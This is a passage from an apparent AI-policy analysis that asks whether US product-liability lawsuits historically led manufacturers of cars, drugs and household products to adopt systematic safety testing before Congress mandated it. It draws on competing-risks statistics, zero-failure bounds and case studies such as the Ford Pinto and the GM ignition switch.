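American testing mandates arrived 50 to 86 years after the first court rulings that let ordinary users sue a manufacturer they hadn't bought from directly. Strict liability began in 1963, less than ten years before the mandates for cars and household products, but after Congress had passed both drug laws. Lawsuits alone had not clearly made systematic testing routine in any of the three industries by the time Congress acted. The dates therefore give a minimum for how long liability would have taken, but no maximum.

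### The lags

| | Cars | Drugs | Household products |
|---|---|---|---|
| First workable claim | *MacPherson*, 1916 | *Thomas v Winchester*, 1852 | *MacPherson*, 1916 |
| Mandate, or law authorising one | Safety Act, 1966 | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 1938 | Consumer Product Safety Act, 1972 |
| Lag from first workable claim | 50 years | 86 years | 56 years |
| Lag from *Greenman* (1963) | under 4 years | none: the laws of 1938 and 1962 came first | under 10 years |
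| Lag from public alarm to statute | about 10 months from Nader's book | about 8 months from Elixir Sulfanilamide, 11 from thalidomide | no single alarm |

The tests people now associate with these industries often came later than the laws in the table. Carmakers did not have to show what a crash would do to a dummy until the 1987 models, about 70 years after *MacPherson*. Drug companies did not have to run controlled trials until 1962, 110 years after *Thomas v Winchester*. In 2008, 92 years after *MacPherson*, Congress first required outside laboratories to test a large class of household goods, namely children's products.

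The lags of less than a year can make Congress look quicker than it was, because they count only from alarms that were soon followed by a law and leave out earlier work. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for requiring approval of frontier AI models, notes that Congress had favoured legislation on drug safety for some time before the Elixir deaths. Kefauver's hearings began almost two years before doctors linked thalidomide to birth defects. For cars, the count could start in 1936, when a conference appointed by President Roosevelt called on manufacturers to build safer bodies voluntarily. Albaum records that the manufacturers ignored the call, and the Safety Act came 30 years later.

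One can also measure the delay from an invention. Almost a decade passed between Volvo's three-point seat belt in 1959 and the federal seat belt mandate in 1968, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study requested by California's governor.

### What the mandates interrupted

Suppose doctors want to know how long a disease takes to kill people, but every patient in their study dies of something else first. The doctors learn only that the disease would have taken longer to kill each patient than the time that patient lived with it. Statisticians call such observations censored and the causes of death competing risks.

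Regulation censored the history of liability in the same way, because in all three industries Congress mandated systematic testing before liability alone had made it routine. We therefore know only that liability alone would have taken more than 50 years for cars, more than 86 for drugs and more than 56 for household products, counting from the first workable claim. We can't tell from these dates whether carmakers would have begun systematic crash testing in 1967 without the Safety Act, or later, or never.

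Studying more industries that Congress regulated would not remove this difficulty. Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that records of which cause came first, and when, are not enough to determine how long one cause would have taken alone. To estimate that, an analyst must assume something about how the causes are related, usually that they are independent, and cannot confirm the assumption from the records. In one of Tsiatis's examples, 37% of animals facing a single risk would survive past age 10. An analyst who observed animals facing two risks, and wrongly assumed that the risks were independent, would estimate 14%, however many animals the study included.

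Liability and regulation were probably not independent. Injuries, medical research and bad publicity helped victims win lawsuits and reformers win votes. If Congress tended to act just as lawsuits were becoming more effective, an estimate that assumes independence will make liability look slower than it was. But firms may also have tested partly to head off a law, as when carmakers offered to write voluntary standards in 1966. Some of the testing before a mandate would then have been due more to the threat of regulation than of damages, and liability alone would have been slower than the record suggests.

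It is also unclear what "liability alone" means. Before 1966, American carmakers faced no federal testing mandate, but they did face state safety laws, government purchasing rules and senators who threatened to legislate. So even the years before the mandates do not show how firms behave when lawsuits are the only pressure on them.

### An upper limit on the yearly rate

A record with no successes still contains some information. Surgeons sometimes report a series of operations without a death. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) point out in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that this does not mean the risk is zero. If a complication has not occurred in n patients, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about 3/n.

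The same reasoning works for years. Suppose that in every year an industry has the same small chance, r, that liability will make systematic testing routine. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains a forecasting model of this kind, which treats each calendar year as one trial with a constant chance of success. The chance of getting through T years without a success is then about e^(−rT). The upper limit is the value of r that makes this chance 5%:

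e^(−rT) = 0.05, so r = −ln(0.05)/T ≈ 3/T

In slides for a NASA electronics workshop, Chen (2023) gives the same formula for parts that have run without a failure. Engineers can add up the hours of all the parts tested, so 231 parts running for 1,000 hours each give 231,000 device-hours.

As an illustration, we can add up the three industries' years in the same way. Counting from the first workable claims, 50, 86 and 56 years make 192, so the upper limit is 3/192, or 1.6% a year. Counting from *Greenman*, cars and household products together give only about 13 years, and the limit is about 22% a year. Liability would need about 44 years to have an even chance of success at 1.6% a year, and about three years at 22%. The years after *Greenman* are therefore too few to show whether strict liability was about to transform product testing when Congress stepped in or would never have done so.

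Each limit is the highest rate that would still produce a blank record one time in 20, not a best estimate. A true rate of zero would fit both records perfectly. Eypasch and colleagues recommend their rule only for more than 30 trials, so the figure for 13 years is rough.

With so few trials, the estimate depends heavily on what the analyst believed beforehand. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, compared several starting assumptions that statisticians treat as neutral, and found that the upper 95% value after ten trials without a success ranged from almost zero to 24%. They recommend using all the available information instead of a neutral assumption. For product testing, that information includes the National Commission chairman's 1970 testimony that companies seldom took preventive measures after losing a case, which favours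 a rate well below 22%.

Another method, Laplace's rule of succession, estimates the chance of success in the next trial as 1/(n + 2) after n failures. That gives about 0.5% for the next year after 192 years of failure, and 7% after 13. But the rule also implies an even chance that liability would have made testing routine in its first year, which is absurd. Tom Davidson found severe problems with the rule in a report for Open Philanthropy that estimated when someone would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any mental task. His alternative lets the forecaster choose the probability of success in the first trial and the date when the trials begin. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the method's central estimates range from the 2030s to the middle of the century,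 depending largely on what counts as a trial. The method is mainly useful as a check on other forecasts, according to the review.

### Which tests count as successes

The calculation assumes no successes, and carmakers are the most serious challenge to that assumption. Ford tested cars regularly against its barrier from 1955, and GM had its own crash laboratories before any federal standard. If we count this as systematic testing and credit it to liability, the record contains one success in 181 years, and the upper limit rises from 1.6% to 2.6%. The number changes little, but the success would show that liability can bring about systematic testing without a mandate.

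The history gives little reason to think that liability led carmakers to start safety testing. Crash research and marketing better explain Ford's early tests, and GM was still denying in 1968 that it had to design cars to be safe in collisions.

Underwriters Laboratories began testing switches and wiring systematically in the 1890s because of fire insurance, not lawsuits. This was more than 20 years before *MacPherson*, so we can't tell from these products how long liability would have taken to produce testing. A serious competing-risks model would need to include insurers and professional bodies as causes of testing, alongside liability and regulation.

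If we counted firms instead of industries, we would probably find some successes. The National Commission found coherent safety engineering programmes at a few of the largest manufacturers, and liability may have helped to create them. The 1.6% limit applies only to testing that becomes routine across a whole industry.

The 1972 cut-off for household products is also debatable. Most of these goods still need no safety test before sale, so the observation period arguably never ended. Until 2016, 53 years after *Greenman*, IKEA was selling chests of drawers that failed the industry's own simple stability test. This counts against the idea that strict liability needed only a little more time. However, the CPSC could already order recalls in those years, so liability was not the only pressure on IKEA.

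### When the clock should start

Drugs contribute 86 of the 192 years. Those years are the hardest to justify counting, because the 1852 ruling helped people harmed by mislabelled drugs but hardly anyone harmed by correctly made ones. Without drugs, the total falls to 106 years and the limit rises to 2.8%.

The 1916 date has problems too. According to *Tort Reform and American Political Economy* (Drake, 2011), the leading tort scholars William Prosser and George Priest disagreed about how quickly *MacPherson* was adopted. Prosser claimed that it soon became the majority rule, while Priest found that only a few jurisdictions had adopted it by 1960. Even in New York the rule took hold gradually, and the state's lower appeal courts both helped and hindered its development (Van Detta, 2026, *Two Steps Forward One Step Back*). Victims also needed lawyers who knew how to bring such cases, and lawyers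 for injured people did not form a national organisation until 1946.

*Greenman* at first bound only California's courts, and many Americans still lacked a strict liability claim when Congress passed the car law in 1966. About 39 states had adopted some form of strict liability by the early 1970s, and 45 had by 1986. Scholars also dispute whether strict liability originally covered bad designs. Priest argued that the drafters of section 402A meant it only for manufacturing defects. Critics reject that reading, but Pushaw (2025) defends it. If Priest is right, the kind of liability that would encourage design tests began later than 1963.

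For crash protection, the best starting date is probably *Larsen* in 1968, when a federal appeals court first held that carmakers must design for collisions. If we start there, Congress acted two years before liability began, so cars add no years to the calculation.

The assumption of a constant rate is just as doubtful. According to Gifford, American law moved from strict liability to negligence in the nineteenth century, adopted strict liability for products in the twentieth, and later moved back towards fault. If the rate changed over time, the 1.6% limit applies only to the average over the whole period, and the rate could have been much higher in the last few years before a mandate.

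The number of lawsuits may be a better measure of how long liability took than the number of years. Drake cites a study of 23 new tort doctrines by Bradley Canon and Lawrence Baum, which found that a state's population and the lawsuits it generated predicted adoption better than political ideology did. If courts and companies learn from cases, a decade with many lawsuits should count for more than one with few. Bommasani and colleagues raise a related problem for AI, which they say is changing many times faster than cars did.

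### How many separate cases there are

Adding up device-hours makes sense for electronic parts because one part's survival normally has no effect on another's. The histories of cars and household products are less independent. The count of years starts with *MacPherson* for both, *Greenman* strengthened claims in both, and the belief that safety does not sell discouraged testing in both. The Senate Commerce Committee also handled both laws during the same wave of consumer protection.

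State courts also influenced one another. *Social Network Analysis and the Diffusion of the Strict Liability Rule* (2018) examined how they adopted strict liability for manufacturing defects between 1963 and 1987. It found that links between courts affected adoption more than economic or political conditions did, and that states in the same federal circuit were an important influence on one another. The 45 states with strict liability therefore amount to far fewer than 45 independent experiments.

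A simple correction is to count each calendar year only once, however many industries it covers. The period from 1852 to 1972 then gives 120 years and a limit of 2.5%. The period after *Greenman* shrinks to less than ten years, and its limit rises to about 31%.

### Choosing the industries

Cars, drugs and household products are famous examples because Congress eventually regulated them. Suppose ten industries had faced similar liability, and lawsuits had brought systematic testing to seven of them without legislation. Someone who studied only the other three would find no successes and could calculate the same limit of 1.6%. That limit would be correct for those three but badly wrong for liability in general, because it would leave out the seven industries where lawsuits had worked.

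Much of the literature on AI governance draws on similar examples. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology. Those concerned with domestic safety often add aviation, drugs or finance, all of them heavily regulated. Bommasani and colleagues chose moments when regulation could have made a difference. That is a sensible way to study policy choices, but it cannot show how often an industry manages without regulation.

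Some industries came to be regulated without needing a disaster first. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that aviation leaders championed the US Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they thought the aeroplane could not reach its commercial potential without federal safety rules. Adding aviation would make the sample less dependent on disasters, but it would add little evidence about liability, because Congress acted only 23 years after the first powered flight.

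Including tobacco would change the result much more. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, but the first federal rule, in 1966, required only a short warning on the packet. In 1998 the four largest American cigarette companies settled with state governments for an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years. If we count the 35 years from *Greenman* to that settlement as years without a success, the total since *Greenman* rises from about 13 years to 48, and the upper limit falls from 22% to about 6%. But tobacco may be a poor comparison, because the companies had already done research that confirmed the danger and had hidden it, so lawsuits were needed more to reveal existing results than to prompt new tests.

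Philosophers call this the reference class problem. An event belongs to many classes, and each can give it a different probability. *Computing Reference Classes* (Loui, 2013) summarises Hans Reichenbach's answer, which was to use the narrowest class that has adequate statistics. For liability and design testing, the narrow classes contain almost no data. All product liability since 1852 gives 192 years, most of them under weak law, but strict liability gives only about 13, and liability for crash protection gives none before the mandate. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference class problem is not really a problem, because probabilities are predictions of models that people construct. On that view, 1.6% and 22% can both be correct, each for its own model, but anyone who uses either number still has to defend its model.

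Hatz argues that a historical comparison can be useful even between very different technologies, such as by showing which policies failed and why. A base rate requires much closer similarity, because it assumes that the past cases and the new one belong to the same population. Cars, drugs and consumer products are a poor match for AI by that standard. They are better evidence of the obstacles that kept lawsuits from producing safety testing, such as missing proof, hidden engineering records and injuries that nobody could trace to a product.

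## Did product lawsuits make products safer?

Researchers who looked for an effect of product liability on accident rates have mostly found none they could measure. Those who studied companies' behavior have found more effects, including changes to designs, warnings and research budgets. Both results can be true because lawsuits prevent accidents only indirectly. A company first has to look for a danger and find it, then change the product and sell enough of the new version to affect the accident statistics. Testing is part of looking for and finding dangers, a step that hardly anyone has measured.

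Most of the studies cover the 1970s and 1980s, when federal rules already applied to cars, drugs and some household products. The studies therefore can't show what liability would have done alone. But the cost of lawsuits grew severalfold in those years, so they can at least show whether a large increase in liability made products much safer.

### Accident rates and the growth of litigation

Insurance premiums roughly indicate when the pressure on manufacturers increased. *The Dimensions of the Product Liability Crisis* reports that premiums rose in the 1960s, grew most in the 1970s and somewhat less in the 1980s, and infers from this timing that new rules about defects and warnings increased litigation more than the adoption of strict liability did.

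George Priest compared accident statistics from the 1970s and 1980s with this growth in litigation. If lawsuits made products safer, accidents should have fallen faster as the suits multiplied. Polinsky and Shavell report in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) that he found no discernible effect.

Priest's figures covered broad categories of accidents, most of which had little to do with defects. Dewees and Trebilcock (1992), in *The Efficacy of the Tort System and Its Alternatives*, note that federal statistics count a product as involved when someone falls off a stepladder or cuts a finger on a kitchen knife. If defects caused 5% of such accidents and lawsuits prevented half of those, the total would fall by only 2.5%, which ordinary changes from year to year could easily hide. Dewees and Trebilcock doubt that anything useful follows from the data. Polinsky and Shavell still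 find Priest's result suggestive, since a large improvement should have shown up unless defects cause only a small share of accidents. But that share may well be small. A member of the National Commission on Product Safety made a similar point in 1970, noting how many of the 20 million injuries in the commission's figure were falls.

The pressure on firms was also weaker than the rise in premiums suggests. Dewees and Trebilcock cite a federal finding that fewer than 3% of 6.7 million people injured while using products filed a claim, so an injury rarely cost the manufacturer anything. The figure does not measure q, the chance that a victim sues and wins, because many of those who did not file had no valid claim.

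Long-term accident trends don't settle the question either. In *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, Viscusi notes that American road deaths fell from 33.38 per 10,000 vehicles in 1913 to 1.51 in 2008, and that accident rates overall show no apparent connection with surges in liability costs. Rates that were already falling may have kept falling for many reasons, and nobody knows how they would have moved without lawsuits.

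Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd went further and concluded that less liability saves lives. They compared states that limited damages or reformed product liability between 1981 and 2000 with states that did not. They estimated that the reforms prevented 24,000 accidental deaths, excluding road deaths. They argue that liability raises the price of goods and services that protect people, so people use less of them. However, the states chose their own reforms and may have differed in other ways that affected deaths. The study also shares Priest's problem, because its death counts do not separate deaths caused by defective products from other accidental deaths.

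### Road deaths and the Ford Pinto

John Graham studied a single product, cars, and tested whether liability had reduced American road deaths between 1950 and 1988. He used regression analysis, a statistical method for separating the effects of several factors, and measured liability by the number of crashworthiness cases a legal database listed for each year. More cases were associated with slightly more deaths, but the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance. Graham concluded that any benefit was "too small and subtle to be detected".

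Goldberg and Zipursky object that his count of cases came from an apparently unpublished paper that did not make clear which cases it included, and that his other measure, deaths, might not follow the same pattern as injuries. The second objection is fairly weak, since fatal and non-fatal crashes tend to rise and fall together. A more serious problem is that federal standards took effect in 1968, the year of the *Larsen* ruling, so 39 yearly figures give little basis for separating the effects of the two. Changes in how much or how fast people drove could also have hidden a small benefit from crashworthiness suits. If the suits had saved 500 people a year, for example, that would have been about 1% of the deaths in 1966.

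Graham also studied five safety problems in detail: the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, Ford transmissions, the Jeep CJ's roll bar, airbags and seat belts, and all-terrain vehicles. For each improvement, he judged whether liability had been necessary, sufficient, a contributing factor or insignificant. He never found it necessary, because other pressures would eventually have produced the same change. Manufacturers mostly responded to regulators and to worries about their reputation. But he usually found that liability had contributed, and sometimes that it had brought a change sooner.

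In Graham's sense, a lawsuit was not necessary if the safer design would eventually have come without it. But a lawsuit that brought the design five years early may still have saved many lives. Graham's remarks on speed are therefore more relevant than his finding on necessity to the question of how long liability takes to work.

The Pinto shows how hard such judgments are. Ford launched the car in 1970 with the fuel tank behind the rear axle, where a rear collision could rupture it. Ford knew from crashing prototypes that the fuel system would leak seriously in a 20-mile-an-hour impact. It could have strengthened the design for a few dollars a car. In May 1972 a Pinto stalled on a California freeway and caught fire when another car hit it. The fire killed the driver, Lily Gray, and badly burned her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw. In February 1978 a jury awarded Grimshaw $125 million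 in punitive damages, which the judge reduced to $3.5 million.

In June 1978 Ford recalled about 1.5 million older Pintos and similar Mercury Bobcats to modify their fuel tanks. By then the magazine *Mother Jones* had made the Pinto notorious, NHTSA had begun a formal investigation, and a stricter federal standard on fuel leaks had applied since the 1977 models. Polinsky and Shavell note that a jury might have taken the recall as an admission of guilt, and they infer that Ford had reasons other than liability for it.

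The effect of the Grimshaw verdict on Ford's Pinto recall is hard to separate from that of the press coverage and the federal investigation, since all three fell within about a year. The recall came four months after the verdict, and Ford risked more punitive damages if it left the fuel tanks alone. But it also came within weeks of NHTSA's initial finding that the cars were defective. Ford had already tested the car, seen it fail and sold it anyway. The verdict gave manufacturers a reason to act on bad test results, but perhaps also a reason to avoid tests that might produce them.

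### Light aircraft and a childhood vaccine

Liability costs grew especially fast for makers of small planes that do not fly scheduled airline routes. Robert Martin reported that the industry's cost of defending and paying claims rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. Andrew Craig estimated that liability costs per death rose from about $17,000 in 1977 to $223,600 in 1985.

Martin and Craig both concluded that lawsuits against aircraft makers had not made flying safer. Martin found that the fatal accident rate fell steeply from 1950 to 1969, before strict liability applied to aircraft makers, and much more slowly from 1970 to 1989.

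Some slowdown was to be expected, because the easiest improvements tend to come first. The lawsuits may also have kept safer planes out of use. Randy Nelson and James Drews found in 2008 that strict liability had increased the accident rate of small planes by depressing sales of new aircraft, so that people went on flying older and more dangerous ones. Accident rates are therefore a poor guide to testing in this industry, since liability could have had this effect even if manufacturers had tested their new designs more carefully than ever.

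Richard Manning studied the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Its manufacturers faced an average of two lawsuits a year from 1978 to 1980 and 217 a year from 1985 to 1987, though the vaccine stayed essentially the same.

Liability for the whooping cough vaccine rose a hundredfold while the vaccine stayed the same, but its makers could not simply redesign a licensed product. Goldberg and Zipursky stress that biology, the state of science and FDA rules left few alternatives. A version with milder side effects reached American children in the 1990s, after the years in which Manning counted lawsuits. The case shows that liability does not produce a quick redesign when science and regulation prevent one. In 1986 Congress created a federal scheme to compensate injured children, partly because it feared that lawsuits would make vaccines scarce or expensive.

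### The dispute between Polinsky and Shavell and Goldberg and Zipursky

Polinsky and Shavell used these studies to attack the usual case for product liability. They argued that liability's only benefit is the safety it adds beyond what customers and regulators already demand. If buyers want cars that don't skid, for example, carmakers will fit electronic stability control without being sued. Liability can add safety when buyers and regulators both overlook a precaution, such as a shield that stops a lawnmower from throwing stones, but a court may overlook it for the same reason.

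In "The Uneasy Case for Product Liability" (2010), Polinsky and Shavell concluded that liability had probably had at most a small effect on the safety of light aircraft, cars and childhood vaccines. They expected the same for other widely sold products with strict regulators and informed buyers, but accepted that the effect might be larger for the average product. They weighed these benefits against the cost of litigation, which is more than a dollar in legal expenses for every dollar that reaches a victim. They saw a stronger case for liability where a product sells in small numbers, or where it harms strangers, such as fishermen after an oil spill, who cannot punish the company by buying from someone else.

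Goldberg and Zipursky replied that weak studies cannot prove that liability has no effect. The studies had little data and rough measures, and they argued that this should not count against liability. They also argued that Polinsky and Shavell had held the alternatives to liability to a lower standard. Polinsky and Shavell had illustrated the power of markets with a handful of products that lost sales after bad publicity, but buyers may learn of a danger only after it has hurt many people. Goldberg and Zipursky gave the example of defective Bridgestone/Firestone tyres, which probably caused several hundred deaths before they were recalled.

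Planes and vaccines are also unusual products. Making a plane fly requires solving many of the same problems as stopping it from crashing, so a manufacturer would work hard on safety even without lawsuits. In *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, Polinsky and Shavell answered that some planes are much safer than others. A manufacturer can, for instance, add backup systems for the landing gear or make a plane harder to stall. They thought the results should also apply to products such as gas cookers if buyers understand the risks and regulation is strict. Their answer seems right but limited, because many household goods meet neither condition.

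The sharpest disagreement was over what the studies had compared. Goldberg and Zipursky said the studies measured only the effect of moving from negligence to liability for defects, and that none had examined what happens when injured customers cannot sue at all. Polinsky and Shavell thought it implausible that negligence law had worked well but the stricter law that followed had added nothing. They argued that if negligence suits had made firms more careful, stricter rules should have made them more careful still and reduced accidents.

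Their own theory gives a reason to doubt this. If courts can observe how careful a firm was, negligence and strict liability can lead it to take the same precautions. Switching between them would then change who pays for the remaining accidents without reducing their number. Courts also often judge a defective design much as they judge carelessness, so the legal change may have been smaller than it sounds.

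But besides the change in the legal standard, victims sued far more often in these years, and manufacturers paid far more. In the model from the first section, a higher q gives a firm more reason to test, so the lack of a safety gain is evidence against the idea that liability makes products safer. The evidence is weak, because in that model a firm's damages could triple without making a costly test worthwhile.

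The two sides also disagreed about publicity. Goldberg and Zipursky argued that markets and agencies work better because lawsuits uncover stories for the press and alert regulators. Polinsky and Shavell accepted that this could happen but doubted that it mattered much for widely sold products, whose faults would probably come to light anyway. They also argued that if such publicity had prevented many accidents, the effect should have appeared in the statistical studies. General Motors recalled the Chevrolet Cobalt four years after this exchange.

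### The General Motors ignition switch

The Cobalt was a small, cheap car that GM sold from the 2005 model year. Its ignition switch turned too easily, so a heavy key ring or a bump from the driver's knee could move it out of the "run" position. That shut off the engine, the power steering and most of the power braking, and kept the airbags from inflating in a crash. GM had used the same switch in other models, including the Saturn Ion.

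GM had known much of this for years. The supplier's tests had shown before production that the switch took less force to turn than GM's specification required, but a GM engineer approved it in 2002. Drivers soon complained that their engines stalled. GM treated this as an inconvenience because its staff did not realise that turning the switch also disabled the airbags. In 2005 it considered several remedies but rejected them because of cost and delay.

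NHTSA had warnings too. In 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper's report on a fatal Cobalt crash linked the switch's position to the airbags' failure to inflate. That year a senior NHTSA official proposed investigating the car's airbags, but the agency decided against it. It looked at the problem again in 2010 and again saw no reason to act.

In March 2010 Brooke Melton, a nurse in Georgia, died when her Cobalt lost power and crashed. Her parents sued GM. Their lawyer, Lance Cooper, hired an engineer, Mark Hood, who compared the switch from her car with a new replacement. The two had the same part number, but the new one was harder to turn because it had a longer plunger and spring. GM had changed the part in 2006 without changing the number, which had misled its own investigators. In April 2013 Cooper asked the engineer who had approved the switch about the discovery. The engineer denied under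 oath that he had authorised any change, but GM documents later showed his signature.

GM settled with the Meltons for $5 million in September 2013 and began recalling cars the following February. By the end of March 2014 the recall covered 2.6 million vehicles worldwide. GM's compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths. In 2015 the company agreed to pay $900 million to resolve a federal criminal case.

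This is strong evidence against the claim that faults in popular products come to light without lawsuits. GM sold the cars in large numbers, under a regulator that could order recalls, yet the defect stayed hidden for about ten years. Hood found it simply by comparing two parts. The lawsuit gave someone outside GM a reason to pay for that comparison and the power to question GM's engineers about it.

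The threat of damages was much less effective at the start. It did not stop GM from approving a switch that had failed to meet the company's own specification. GM had the test result and ignored it, as Ford had with the Pinto, and it settled earlier suits over Cobalt crashes without tracing the cause. The recall would not have shown up in Graham's kind of regression, even if his data had run to 2014, because a hundred or so deaths over a decade are too few to notice among tens of thousands of road deaths every year.

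### What companies changed

Looking inside companies is a better way to learn whether liability affects testing. For RAND's *Designing Safer Products* (1983), George Eads and Peter Reuter interviewed product safety officials at major manufacturers. According to Goldberg and Zipursky, the study found that liability influenced design decisions more than regulation or concern for reputation did, but that it often gave companies no clear indication of what to do differently.

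Safety officials may overrate the threat of lawsuits because it justifies their jobs. But their answers are consistent with the idea that lawsuits give companies a reason to take safety seriously without showing them which tests to run. A federal standard can specify the test, such as crashing a car into a barrier at 30 miles an hour.

Lawyers and engineers in the car industry made the same complaint. Babcock (1994), a GM lawyer writing in *Approaches to Product Liability Risk in the U.S. Automotive Industry*, describes six imaginary lawsuits over the fuel tank of one model. One plaintiff says the tank should have been on the left, another says the right, and a third says either side would have been fine. All three win, but three more plaintiffs make the same arguments and lose. The juries don't explain their decisions, and the verdicts arrive years after the engineers have finished the design.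 As a result, Babcock says, design suits affect car engineers far less than federal standards do.

That is the opposite of what Eads and Reuter heard. The industries involved may explain the difference, since the federal car standards ran to almost 400 pages while makers of many other products had few rules to follow. Babcock also had a professional interest in showing that suits against his employer did no good. He was more willing to accept that liability helped with manufacturing defects, where it reinforces the demand for products that match their specifications. Early product suits are consistent with this, since courts such as the one in *MacPherson* asked manufacturers to inspect parts.

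François Castaing, who ran vehicle engineering at Chrysler, writes in *The Effects of Product Liability on Automotive Engineering Practice* (1994) that Ford faced more than 1,000 product liability cases in the United States in 1992, while Ford of Europe faced one. If lawsuits produced safe cars, American cars should have been the safest in the world, yet Volvo and Mercedes led the field. This is good evidence that a carmaker can lead in safety without many lawsuits at home, but weaker evidence that lawsuits do nothing, because Volvo and Mercedes also sold cars in America and could expect to be sued there.

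Castaing and other engineers in the same collection thought lawsuits did harm, chiefly by making people wary of criticising or changing a design. Lawsuits also took up time. Jones and Hunziker (1994), in *Overview and Perspectives*, quote an estimate from the light aircraft industry that preparing documents for lawsuits sometimes took 20% of engineers' working hours. Those engineers could have spent some of that time testing planes.

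A survey of companies that the Conference Board, a business research group, published in 1988 found effects in both directions. Dewees and Trebilcock give the figures:

| Effect of liability costs | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| Improved warnings | 47% |
| Stopped making a product line | 36% |
| Made particular products safer | 35% |
| Made a whole product line safer | 33% |
| Decided against a new product | 30% |
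| Stopped some product research | 21% |

About a third of the companies said that liability had made their products safer. The most common response, improving warnings, was also the cheapest. None of the answers was directly about testing, although a company usually has to investigate a product somehow before it can improve it. Polinsky and Shavell distrust such surveys because the surveys do not measure accidents and because the Conference Board's 1986 and 1987 surveys gave markedly different results.

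Financial evidence avoids some of the problems with asking executives. Viscusi and Joni Hersch examined 29 product liability lawsuits and found that awards against a company significantly lowered its share price relative to similar firms. Newspaper reports of pending suits also lowered it. Investors evidently took the cases seriously, which gave managers a reason to do the same. Insurance also protected companies less than before. Dewees and Trebilcock report that from the early 1980s firms increasingly insured themselves or accepted higher deductibles. Such firms keep more of the savings when a test prevents an injury.

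Viscusi and Michael Moore found that higher liability costs went with more company spending on product research at low and moderate levels of liability, but with less where liability costs were very high relative to sales. In *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* (1994), Susan Rose-Ackerman notes that only eleven industries fell into the high-liability group, including one with asbestos manufacturers and another with the makers of fireworks and battery acid. The results therefore suggest that more liability meant more research in most industries.

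Viscusi himself is more pessimistic, concluding that liability has often held back new products. He also warns that cause and effect are hard to separate, since firms that launch more new products may attract more lawsuits. Research spending is only a loose measure of safety testing, because a company that spends more on product research may be looking for hazards or trying to make the product cheaper or faster.

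Liability can also make existing rules more effective. Rose-Ackerman cites an unpublished study by David Weil, which found that custom woodworking firms mostly obeyed federal workplace safety rules even though inspectors rarely enforced them. Weil suggested that the firms feared larger damages or higher insurance costs if someone got hurt while they were breaking a rule. If he was right, lawsuits may do more to encourage testing once regulations specify which tests a careful company should run.

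### Newer evidence from medical devices

More recent studies follow particular companies and products over time, which makes it easier to separate the effects of liability from other influences. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) examines a sudden rise in the liability risk facing American companies that supplied polymers for medical implants. After the maker of a jaw implant went bankrupt in 1990, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied one of the implant's materials. Suppliers earned little from implants, and several stopped selling to implant makers.

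Galasso and Luo compared innovation in implants with innovation in similar fields before and after this shock. Innovation in implants fell sharply, while the suppliers' patenting of polymers did not change significantly. The polymer companies could thus reduce their liability without any testing, by leaving a small and risky market. In Shavell's terms, the implant maker was judgment-proof, and its victims sued a richer company that knew less about the finished product.

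Their later paper, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, combines records of lawsuits with records of new products from leading medical device companies. After a lawsuit, both the defendant and its competitors introduced fewer new devices of the type in dispute. They did not cut back on other types or patent less. The lawsuits also appear to have led companies to develop safer devices.

This is the most direct support in the newer research for the idea that lawsuits improve safety. It also fits the view that companies respond most strongly to the danger someone has just sued over, since the decline in new products did not spread to other kinds of device. But the FDA already regulated these companies and required evidence of safety for many of their riskier products. Galasso and Luo found that regulation also affected the lawsuits. The likelihood of a suit changed substantially with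 how much information about injuries was public and whether federal law overrode state law.

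## When does liability discourage testing or miss a danger?

A company has a reason not to test a product if injured people would need the test results to win their lawsuits. This applies mostly to slow harms such as cancer, where nobody can see what caused the illness. When a product visibly causes an injury, a lack of testing usually counts against its maker. Liability also misses some well-understood dangers, because the harm is spread too thinly for anyone to sue or is too large for the company to pay for.

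### Why a firm may prefer not to know

Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, traces the problem to the rules of proof. Someone who blames a chemical for her cancer must show that it can cause that cancer and that it probably caused hers. All American courts require some scientific research as proof, so if nobody has done any, she loses, however careless the maker was. She can rarely do the research herself, because a government study of a single chemical takes about six to eight years and the maker may be entitled to keep the product's composition secret.

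When a company tests its product and finds a danger, it creates evidence that victims lacked, which helps them prove that the product causes harm. The result also shows what the company knew, so a jury may add punitive damages for outrageous conduct if the company keeps selling the product. Law professor Margaret Berger argued in *Eliminating General Causation* (1997) that a company may rationally decide not to test and disclose.

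In the first section's model, q, the chance that a victim sues and wins, was fixed. Here q depends on whether the company tests. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a chemical is dangerous and would do $1 billion of harm. A $2 million test would show whether it is dangerous, and replacing it would cost $100 million. Without the test, q is only 2%, so the company expects to pay $2 million in damages. Testing the chemical, and replacing it if necessary, would cost $12 million on average. The company therefore skips the test, even though testing would save society $88 million on average.

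Now suppose the harm is a burn, which victims can easily trace, and q is 40% even without a test. Skipping the test now costs the maker $40 million in expected damages, so the maker runs the test. In this example, the maker tests whenever q without a test is above 12%.

Companies have less incentive to test products already on sale. Replacing a dangerous product protects future customers, but the test that revealed the danger may give past customers the evidence they lacked to sue. A company that tests before the first sale has no past customers who could sue, but if it finds a small risk and decides to accept it, it still leaves a record for plaintiffs to find.

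Wagner reports that Shavell, in a 1992 model, found that if courts judge a firm's care by what it actually knew, information can leave the firm worse off, so it may refuse even a very cheap test. Strict liability solves this problem in Shavell's model because the firm pays for the harm whatever it knew. Wagner objects that this assumes victims can prove their case without the firm's help.

### Asbestos and tobacco

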